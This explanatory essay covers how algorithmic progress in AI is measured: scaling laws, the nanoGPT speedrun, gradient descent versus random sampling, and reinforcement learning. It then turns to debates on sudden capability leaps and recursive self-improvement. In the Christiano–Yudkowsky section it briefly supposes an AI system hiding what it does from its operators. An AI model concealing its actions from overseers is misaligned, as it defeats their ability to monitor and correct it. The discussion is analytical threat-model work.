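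Scaling laws let researchers compare designs, or ways of spending compute, by extrapolating their performance to larger scales. These forecasts can be wrong, as OpenAI's 2020 law was. Under that law, the best use of ten times more compute was a model about 5.4 times bigger trained on only 1.9 times as much data. Under the Chinchilla law of 2022, model size and data should grow roughly equally, by about 3.2 times each. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, recount that later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, some parameters being left out of the count and a poorly chosen training schedule.

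They also give a formula for how much compute the corrected advice saves. The advice saves almost nothing at 10^19 operations, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and a factor of about 18 at 10^24. The formula assumes that the Chinchilla law is exactly right. If it is, experiments at 10^19 operations would have given researchers no reason to prefer either rule.

### The nanoGPT speed record

Unlike most published papers, the nanoGPT speedrun shows how one improvement leads to the next, because contributors publish the code for every record. They compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight chips, and each record improves on the previous one's code. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

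One of METR's researchers used an AI coding tool to sort the records by where each idea came from.

| Source of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented during the speedrun | 1.6× |

Most of the progress therefore came from applying existing knowledge. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention. The share rose to a third among later records, once contributors had used up much of the published work. The early invention was Muon, a new procedure for updating the weights, which developers later used in far larger models such as Kimi K2. A later invention stores information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, and combines a 2017 technique with ideas from a DeepSeek project.

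The gains came mostly from reducing computation, not just from faster code. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates, also with AI tools, that the number of operations fell roughly in line with training time. Progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 before dropping to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

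People in the speedrun also built on code they didn't fully understand. For months, the compiled program had silently ignored a setting for how far back attention could look. An AI agent found the fault. METR lists four records that credit an agent alongside a person, but says they reveal little about the agents' ability because nobody knows how much the people helped or how many attempts failed. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran its own agents on the task, found they were good at combining and tuning methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

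### Measuring progress in units of compute

Researchers measure such progress by how much compute a better method saves. If an old method needs 10 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2, the saving is fivefold.

There are two ways to estimate savings from the published record. One is to pick a level of performance and find how much compute successive models needed to reach it. The other is to fit a formula to many models at once, such as

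score = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × year

Here a is the gain from ten times as much compute, and b is the gain from a year of better methods. A year of better methods then gives the same gain as multiplying compute by 10^(b/a). If a is 10 points and b is 5, the multiplier is 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a more elaborate version to more than 200 results on two standard text collections from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this rate implies a total reduction in the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute used for training grew by a factor of about ten million.

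### How much comes from a few changes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the changes behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, altered one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. The separate reductions, including the one from switching from an LSTM, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together cut compute by only a factor of 7.9, so their benefits overlapped.

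They then trained LSTMs and modern transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute rises. To match the loss of a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor that grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold rise in C multiplies that factor by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Someone who tested both designs only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its eventual value.

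By contrast, an early-style transformer and a modern one had nearly the same exponent, so the smaller changes since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate of a typical leading model's compute in 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
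| All the other changes included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total. Because savings multiply, this share is measured on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. On this evidence, one new architecture, whose benefit grew as budgets grew, produced much of the progress that had seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions.

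The exact figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the curves extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 operations held fixed. More tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. The two large changes still dominated in every version of the exponent check, so their importance is more credible than the figure of 3,360.

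The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers with a feature that always halves the compute needed. The saving over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress is zero. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the saving over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that their work "conclusively" proves the usual model of algorithmic progress wrong, which is too strong a claim for experiments this small.

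### Why later estimates disagree

Epoch AI lists estimates of the yearly saving that range from about 1.1 to 300 times, including their margins of error. The author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

The choice of target is one cause. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image test had halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% had halved every 0.67 months. Few models reach a high target, so one or two of them can determine the result.

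Another is that developers who use more compute or data may also have better or worse methods than the rest. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that if groups with weaker methods compensate with more data, extra data looks less useful than it is, and the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. His first rough estimate is that this overstates progress about ninefold, which would lengthen Ho and colleagues' halving time from 8 months to 6 years.

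Better data may also explain gains that people attribute to better designs. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it explains most of them. Epoch AI finds this plausible because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years apart, don't look different enough to explain the millionfold saving that a tenfold saving each year would imply.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested the idea in September 2026 by combining open model recipes with public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two. The test probably undervalues the recipes because many of their features are meant to keep very large training runs from breaking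 down, which small runs rarely do. Small models may also gain more from carefully filtered text. Gundlach and colleagues could not have seen this effect because they used the same text throughout.

The joint saving in the podcast's experiment is 1.57 times a year. METR cites two analyses that put progress from GPT-2 to the nanoGPT record at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. These small-scale figures are well below Ho and colleagues' rate. That would be expected if the biggest gains need large budgets, but bias in the published literature could also explain the difference.

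*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over its sample, while shared improvements in method contributed a factor of 7.5. Private know-how made a larger difference than shared methods, with some companies needing up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same performance. Efficiency also varied considerably between models from the same developer. The paper considers this consistent with experimentation and uncertainty about how a training run will turn out.

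### How structured the human search is

Human researchers clearly build on earlier results. The transformer developed from earlier work on attention, and each nanoGPT record starts from the previous one. This makes human research at least a form of local search.

Knowledge carries over to new problems less often. Attention, gated layers and Muon all proved useful beyond the setting in which people first tried them, but most of the changes that Narang's and Zhao's teams tested did not. Researchers are even less able to predict whether a new design will work, and they usually have to train it to find out. Even then, the trial may be too small to reveal a benefit that grows with scale.

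The published record makes the search look more successful than it is, because researchers seldom report the ideas that failed. The modifications in both retests had already worked in someone's experiments, so the success rate among all the ideas researchers try must be lower. Chance can also make a useless change look like an improvement. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, a laboratory that tried 20 useless changes once each would expect the best one to beat the baseline by about 0.4 percentage points. Four of the six apparent improvements in their study gained only about 0.5. The largest developers run many more trials than anyone publishes. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

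## Is training itself a guided search or close to random sampling?

People may choose an architecture by trial and error, but they set the weights by gradient descent, which follows a measured slope at every step. Even so, some researchers argue that training ends up with much the same networks that random sampling would produce, given enough samples. Gradient descent is far faster, but if nearly all the networks that fit the training data are of one kind, both methods will mostly find that kind.

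Nobody disputes that training is much faster than guessing weights at random. Suppose a network has to sort images into two classes, and random weights give each image a random label. The chance of labelling all m training images correctly is then 1 in 2^m, so guessing would take about 65,000 tries on average for 16 images and 4.3 billion for 32. For 10,000 images, the number of tries has about 3,000 digits. Real networks don't label images quite this randomly, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

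### Would sampling find the same networks?

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks by drawing random weights until a network got every training example right. With few training examples, this guess-and-check method did about as well on unseen images as gradient descent. If this result holds, the architecture must already make networks that work on new examples more likely, because random guessing doesn't favour them.

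Slides for the paper *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) show guess-and-check on only 16 images of handwritten digits from two classes. For 100 to 1,000 images, the team used other methods, such as Pattern Search, which improves the weights without computing gradients. Pattern Search still builds on its earlier results, so its success shows that training can work without gradients but doesn't show that blind sampling would work.

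Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, studied larger training sets. In their main experiment, they used 10,000 images to train a network with about 1.9 million parameters to tell even digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network fitted all the training images, and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as even or odd, but a few dozen of them accounted for 90% of the trained networks.

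There were too many images for guess-and-check, so the team estimated its results using a Gaussian process, which describes mathematically how infinitely wide networks with random weights behave. The estimate favoured the same few dozen labellings as gradient descent. Labellings found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the samples. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for sampling.

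Mingard and colleagues explain the match by how many settings of the weights produce each labelling. If one labelling takes up a vastly larger region of the possible weights than another, random weights are more likely to land in it, and gradient descent is more likely to reach it. The match was much weaker when they randomised 20% of the training labels. Gradient descent then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for sampling, and only 24% of its networks produced labellings that sampling also found.

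Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with Chiang et al.'s guess-and-check comparison, which had started gradient descent from unusually large weights. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network gets every training example right, the loss and its slopes are close to zero and training nearly stops. The size of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check in this way, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network chooses.

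Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 LeNets per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Average accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from large starting weights | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Gradient descent also improved networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all 16 training images, but further training raised their average accuracy on new images from 82.5% to 95%. So only a small share of the networks that fit the training data do well on new images, and gradient descent finds them far more often than random sampling would.

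Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of their networks to see what the architecture contributes. On the digit images, their LeNets ranged from 198 to 43,746 parameters. Wider networks did better after gradient descent but hardly any better after guess-and-check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse after guess-and-check, and worse or no better after gradient descent, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. None of their networks had more than about 102,000 parameters, and most training sets had 32 images or fewer. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

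Differences in training set size and sampling method help reconcile the two sets of results. Many poor networks can fit 16 images, but 10,000 images rule out most of them whichever method is used. Mingard and colleagues found that the match became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Their sampling was also stricter than guess-and-check. In the main experiment it favoured networks whose outputs were close to target values of −1 and 1, while guess-and-check accepts a network that only just gets each image right. So the architecture strongly influences which solutions training finds, but gradient descent adds its own bias, which matters most when data is scarce.

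### Hidden progress on sparse parity

A long flat loss curve followed by a sudden drop looks like the result of blind search. Baherwani and colleagues saw this curve when transformers learned which input bits mattered, and suggested in a companion post that the network was in effect searching among possible patterns.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a version of that task with a single answer, called sparse parity. The network must tell whether k fixed positions in a row of n random bits contain an odd or even number of ones. For n = 50 and k = 3, the number of possible sets of relevant bits is

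(50 × 49 × 48) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 19,600

Finding two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer. Suppose the relevant bits are 4, 17 and 30. A rule that uses bits 4, 17 and 31 is right only half the time, because bits 30 and 31 match only half the time. Accuracy therefore gives a search no guidance until it tries the right set.

A random search with a 1 in 19,600 chance per try would succeed within 1,000 tries about 5% of the time, although half of such searches would need more than about 13,600. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials of gradient descent on a parity task, and none succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time, even when the random training examples differed. Making the network wider soon stopped speeding up learning, whereas a random search that made more guesses in parallel would have kept getting faster.

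The guidance comes from small differences between the slopes. To see how, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the answer is the product of the relevant bits. Take 51 bits, of which only two, a and b, matter. Now take a single unit whose weights all equal 1, so that it is active when most of the bits are +1. With a simple choice of loss, the slope for each weight is, apart from its sign, the average of

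answer × bit × (1 if the unit is active, 0 if it is not)

For the weight on a, the first two factors give a × b × a, which equals b because a × a is always 1. When most bits are +1, b is slightly more likely to be +1, so the average is about 0.056. For an irrelevant bit c, the product is a × b × c, and its average is only about 0.001 in magnitude. The slopes for the relevant bits are therefore about 49 times as large as those for the irrelevant bits, even though this unit cannot compute the answer.

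Each training step strengthens the relevant weights a little, but the network's answers improve only when those weights are large enough to stand out from the rest. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure showed gradual progress while the loss was still flat, and it distinguished real learning from training on random labels.

Gradient descent was not especially fast on this task, because the number of steps grew steeply with k. That growth was close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of learning methods. Someone who knew that exactly three bits mattered might do about as well by checking all 19,600 sets of three. But the network starts without that knowledge, and there are about 10^15 sets if any number of bits could matter.

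Barak's team proved its result for ordinary networks only for even values of k and very large batches of data. For three relevant bits (k = 3), the evidence comes from experiments and from a simplified architecture that is easier to analyse. Still, a sudden drop in loss is clearly not enough to show that a network found the solution by luck. The results also give some reason to doubt Baherwani and colleagues' proposal that extra attention heads help by searching separately, although Barak's team tested wider networks rather than more heads.

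### Random guesses around a trained model

Guessing works much better once gradient descent has produced a capable model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to all the weights of trained language models. They made up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, tested each on a small set of problems and kept the best 50, which voted on the answers to new problems. The copies were independent, so this is random search over weights, much like the random search over architectures described earlier.

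The method raised the accuracy of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters, by about 20 percentage points on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Across a range of tests, it mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same training compute. But the comparison favoured the random method, because its answers came from a vote among 50 copies, while the models trained with reinforcement learning answered once. Those models also improved when Gan and Isola took a vote over 50 of their attempts.

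The method scored close to zero on untrained networks of any size. It didn't help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, and large gains began at around 1.5 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of random changes that raised a model's score grew with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that good solutions are rare around small models but common around large, well-trained ones.

Some of the gains had little to do with reasoning. On the GSM8K word problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 19.0 percentage points from answers that had been correct but in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points from problems that the original model had got wrong.

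Many of the apparent improvements also disappear on new problems. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a smaller search with 300 random changes to each of 18 models. The researchers kept the 20 best changes for each model and tested them on separate GSM8K problems. Some changes still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did. Most of the selected changes had probably been lucky on the first set of problems.

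Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected the best copies and combined their answers by vote. They also tried a simpler method, in which they had the unchanged model answer each question 50 times with some randomness and took the most common answer. These are their results for OLMo-3.

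| Test | Unchanged model, one answer | Random weight changes | Random token preferences | Unchanged model, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |

Voting makes better use of what a model can already do, because its mistakes often differ from one attempt to the next. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers, the right answer will nearly always win a vote among 50 attempts. For weaker models, selecting good copies before the vote still made an important difference.

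Dufour and colleagues show that the gains can be explained without useful specialists close to a trained model's weights, though they don't rule out that such specialists exist. Either way, the random changes helped only because earlier training had produced a model that was often close to the right answer.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same doubt applies to reinforcement learning. It might teach new abilities, or it might make the model use existing ones more often.

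A single score can't distinguish between the two. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 40%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and have an 87% chance of solving B, while the new model would still never solve B.

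*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the reasoning models produced after reinforcement learning was already among the outputs the original models could generate. The range of problems the models could solve often narrowed during training, and six popular reinforcement learning algorithms performed similarly. The paper also found that distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, could add new reasoning patterns.

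How much this matters depends on how many attempts a model can need and still count as "already able". A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in 10 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. The original model could already get each step right some of the time, but for anyone using the model, the ability to solve the whole problem is new.

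*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if it uses a curriculum, usually one that moves from easier problems to harder ones. This may help because a model that never solves a hard problem can't learn from a reward for correct answers. Easier problems let it succeed and build up the steps it needs, much as partial improvements helped evolution in AutoML-Zero. The disagreement may therefore be partly about particular training methods rather than what reinforcement learning can do in principle.

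Gan and Isola found that on some tasks, most of their random weight changes improved accuracy. They suggest that this may partly explain why other researchers have sometimes improved models by training them on random or misleading rewards. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

For the models in these studies, most of the ability seems to come from the initial training, and later methods make it more reliable. This fits the finding in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicts its performance afterwards. It is less clear whether this holds for models that go through far more reinforcement learning. Gan and Isola's gains levelled off as they tried more random changes and larger models, and they suggest that further gains may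 require a more structured search, farther from the original weights.

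## Does the kind of search make a sudden leap in capability more or less likely?

Random changes to a network's weights helped only when the network was already capable, so they are unlikely to produce a large leap by themselves. A search over architectures might produce one, because it could reach a design that no earlier search had come near. Such a leap would be a discontinuity, an advance far larger than past progress on the same measure would suggest.

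### A billion-dollar architecture search

People who study AI risk have argued about an imagined case in which a leading company spends a billion dollars on one architecture search, in a search space slightly different from earlier ones. The search finds a complicated design, and the company uses it to train a network that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, when no earlier system had come close.

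Sceptics reply that this would require a fragile design, one that any slight change would break. Local search moves by small changes, so it relies on some slight variants of a good design being nearly as good. If every variant fails, the search can reach the design only by starting there or by luck. If the design isn't fragile, weaker versions of it also work, and earlier searches should have found some of them.

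Defenders of the scenario answer that the design doesn't have to be fragile. Capability could rise gradually inside the billion-dollar search, as the program tests many nearly human-level designs before reaching the best one. People outside the company would still see a leap, because the intermediate designs would all have come from the same search.

It then matters why earlier searches found nothing similar. A company would normally try a ten-million-dollar search and a hundred-million-dollar search first. It would skip them only if it had a reason to expect the largest search to succeed and the smaller ones to fail, which a company working by trial and error doesn't have. Defenders of the sudden-leap view concede that a hundred-million-dollar search would probably come first, but they don't think it would necessarily come close to the largest search's result. Two runs of a local search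 can follow very different paths when only the random seed differs, so the largest run might succeed through luck.

Sceptics can also apply the fragility argument to the people who set up the search. If most changes to the search space or method would ruin the result, the right set-up is hard to find by trial and error. Otherwise, earlier set-ups should have produced weaker but noticeable successes. Defenders suggest that an automated search could do much of this trial and error without people. The architecture searches of 2017 to 2020 give little support to that suggestion, because people had supplied most of the structure, but AgentNAS has since shown that a language model can write a useful search space.

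Replacing people with an automated process doesn't guarantee a leap either. To cause one, the process would have to be much faster or better than people on the day it replaced them. But then a slightly worse version would probably have been worth using earlier.

### What ten times as many trials can buy

Some of this disagreement is about probability, and random search is the simplest case to check. Making ten times as many independent draws raises the chance of finding a successful design at most tenfold. If one design in 10^10 succeeds, a search of 10^8 draws has a 1.0% chance of finding one, and a search of 10^9 draws has a 9.5% chance.

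This limits how often the larger search succeeds, but not how far ahead its best design will be, which depends on how quality varies between designs. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, n draws divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The best draw is on average one gap below 1, so its expected quality is n/(n + 1). Some other distributions give larger gains.

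| How quality varies | Expected best of 100 draws | Expected best of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Heavy tail: the share of designs above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1 | 18 | 56 |

The larger search improves the expected best result by less than 1% if quality is evenly spread, but more than triples it under the heavy-tailed distribution. If the share of designs with quality above x is x^(−k), with k greater than 1, drawing ten times as many designs multiplies the expected best result by about 10^(1/k). This factor approaches ten as k approaches 1.

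Even with a heavy tail, the second-best design is usually similar in quality to the best. Under the 1/x² rule, the best design is more than twice as good as the next best in a quarter of searches and more than ten times as good in only 1%, however many designs the search draws. But both designs may come from the same search, in which case the second-best gives outsiders no earlier warning.

The standard image searches look more like the evenly spread case, since the best random design in Yang and colleagues' test barely beat the average one. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so designs with similar scores could still perform very differently on harder tasks.

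### Do near-successes come first?

Designs that nearly succeed should be more common than designs that fully succeed, so a smaller, earlier search should be more likely to find a near success. How much warning this gives depends on how much more common near successes are. Suppose again that one design in 10^10 succeeds fully and that the earlier search makes 10^8 draws.

| Share of designs that nearly succeed | Chance that the earlier search finds one |
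|---|---|
| 1 in 10^9 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10^8 | 63% |
| 1 in 10^7 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10^6 | almost 100% |

If near-successes are ten times as common as full successes, the earlier search has about a 10% chance of finding a near-success. They have to be about 300 times as common for that chance to reach 95%. Nobody has measured this ratio for human-level designs, and nobody can until one exists.

The ratio of near-successes to full successes depends heavily on how fragile the design is. Suppose a design consists of 1,000 choices with ten options each, and only one combination succeeds fully. There are 9,000 designs that differ from it in one choice. If all of them nearly succeed, near-successes are at least 9,000 times as common as full successes. If all of them fail completely, trying them would give no sign that a full success was close.

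This supports the sceptics if good architectures tolerate small changes, as they do in the standard search spaces for image models. But random sampling would almost never find even a design that nearly works among 10^1000 possibilities, so a search of a space that large would have to be guided by its earlier results.

### Searches that build on earlier trials

The tenfold limit doesn't hold for a guided search. In the earlier AutoML-Zero example, a working program needs five changes, each with a 1 in 100 chance per trial. If the search can keep each change as it appears, its chances of finding a working program are as follows.

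| Number of trials | Chance of finding all five changes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

Increasing the budget tenfold raises the chance of success almost 300-fold. A guided search can therefore produce a much larger difference in the chance of success between two budgets than random sampling. Skipping an intermediate budget also matters more, because the search with 300 trials would usually have found two or more of the changes.

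But the owner of the search can also see the partial improvements that guide it, so they serve as a warning. Even the search with 100 trials has a 63% chance of finding at least one change, which would raise the score. If only the complete set of changes raised the score, the owner would get no warning, but the tenfold limit would apply again.

Sparse parity, the task of finding which few input bits matter, shows that a search can be guided toward a solution without any visible warning that it is getting close. The solution is fragile when judged by accuracy, but gradient descent still finds it by following the slope of the loss. The claim that local search can't find fragile designs is therefore true only if the search uses the same score that makes them look fragile. That experiment searched over weights, and it is unclear whether a similar hidden signal exists for whole architectures.

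A better argument for the billion-dollar scenario is that some runs may be luckier than others. Suppose that only one local search in 100 reaches an unusually good region and the others stop at mediocre designs. Ten runs would all miss that region 90% of the time, and a hundred would all miss it 37% of the time. Researchers could learn little from the failed runs about what a lucky one could find. However, in the benchmark of 423,624 architectures, single runs of evolutionary search varied by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

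### When the money buys larger models

A company could instead use ten times as much compute to train each design, and the evidence on emergence would then apply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A tenfold increase would therefore add about 15 points, which is about a year of recent progress and enough to raise scores on some benchmarks from 10% to 90%.

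A single increase in compute could produce a dramatic result on a particular test, but it would be much less likely to take a system from far below human level to matching people at most intellectual work. The relationship between compute and performance has looked close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude of compute, although that estimate comes from comparing different models rather than enlarging one design.

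A single run can still differ from the average, as some did in the experiments on adding long numbers, and a company might not be able to tell from its smaller models how likely that is.

A new architecture and a larger budget can also reinforce each other, as they did when the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. A company can make a leap less surprising by training several sizes of each design and comparing how quickly their losses fall as the models get larger.

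### Gradual progress or a rare insight

The argument about architecture search is part of a wider disagreement about how technology improves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects gradual progress. He argues that valuable inventions usually take a lot of work, and that large rewards attract more people to do it. The first version tends to be poor, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was, and an industry is already improving the invention by the time it matters. He expects that a field as large as AI has few ideas left that take little work and have enormous effects. His test for gradual progress is whether world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

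Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the early 2000s, accepts that every powerful system will have some precursor, but denies that the precursor must have a similar effect on the world. Nearly all of the first nuclear reactor's technology was already in place an hour before it sustained a chain reaction. Operators can still catch an AI system that can hide 95% of what it does, but not one that can hide everything.

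Yudkowsky's main biological example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar in most respects, but only humans build power stations and spacecraft. He concludes that a small change in design can sometimes bring many abilities at once. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for this kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so they will find and improve the partial versions that evolution passed over. Yudkowsky thinks this shows only that AI could develop differently from human intelligence, not that it will.

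Christiano's argument explains why developers should notice ideas that are already useful, but it applies less to ideas that show no benefit until they are complete. Yudkowsky's examples show that thresholds exist, but not that AI research is close to one. The chimpanzee example also doesn't show how many intermediate steps there were, because the species between chimpanzees and modern humans are extinct.

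The transformer supports parts of both positions. It was a single change with an unusually large effect, but the benefit grew with training budgets, so the gains came gradually over years.

Progress in the nanoGPT speed record came in much smaller steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* counts 82 improvements, each of which sped up training by about 4% on average. METR's interviews and an AI model's estimates both suggested that people spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% gain, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. However, the contest is a poor test for rare insights that need scale, because every entrant trains a small model to the same loss.

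A related question is whether intelligence consists of many separate skills or a few general ones. In 2020 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised several interviews on the subject in the Alignment Newsletter. The economist Robin Hanson expected intelligence to be a large collection of fairly narrow tools. Developers would have to find these tools one by one, which would make a sudden leap unlikely.

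Shah also considered gradual progress much more likely than a discontinuity, but he suspected that only a few underlying abilities explain why people learn so many tasks quickly. One might be the ability to absorb what others know. If AI systems approached human level on these abilities, the number of tasks on which they beat people could rise suddenly even though each ability had improved smoothly, because many tasks would cross the threshold of human performance at about the same time.

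Adam Gleave, another researcher in the Alignment Newsletter summary, saw little reason to expect discontinuous progress, because AI was advancing through more computation rather than fundamental insights. But he also thought there was about a 50% chance that the first human-level system would be radically different from existing ones. A new kind of system could still arrive gradually, with weaker versions coming first.

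### AI systems that speed up the search

A leap could also build up over several rounds if each AI system helped people find a better successor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when this feedback would keep accelerating progress without any growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of compute. In its main calculation, the strength of the feedback is

strength = r × s × c

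Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability. The factor s is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch index, and c is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e. Progress accelerates by itself if the product r × s × c is greater than 1.

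The paper sets r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It sets c at 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise capability just as extra compute does. Then s must exceed 1/6.5, so each index point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

The paper compares this threshold with a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude. Between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the company's models gained 16 index points. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, which gives a gain of about 9% per point. According to the paper, even this figure is very likely too high.

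At 9%, the strength of the feedback is about 0.56. Suppose research effort rises by 10%. Efficiency eventually rises by 10% too, which adds 0.65 index points and raises research effort by another 5.6%. The next rounds add 3.2%, 1.8% and so on, bringing the total increase to about 23%. The feedback more than doubles the original increase, but it fades because each round is smaller than the last. If the strength were above 1, each round would be larger.

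The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, another estimate the paper cites, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% gain. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, as the paper reports for small models, the threshold is about 42%. The productivity figure is just as uncertain. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point if spread over the same 16 points.

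These averages could also hide a recent increase. According to the paper, the effect of each extra point on research is probably growing. It cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

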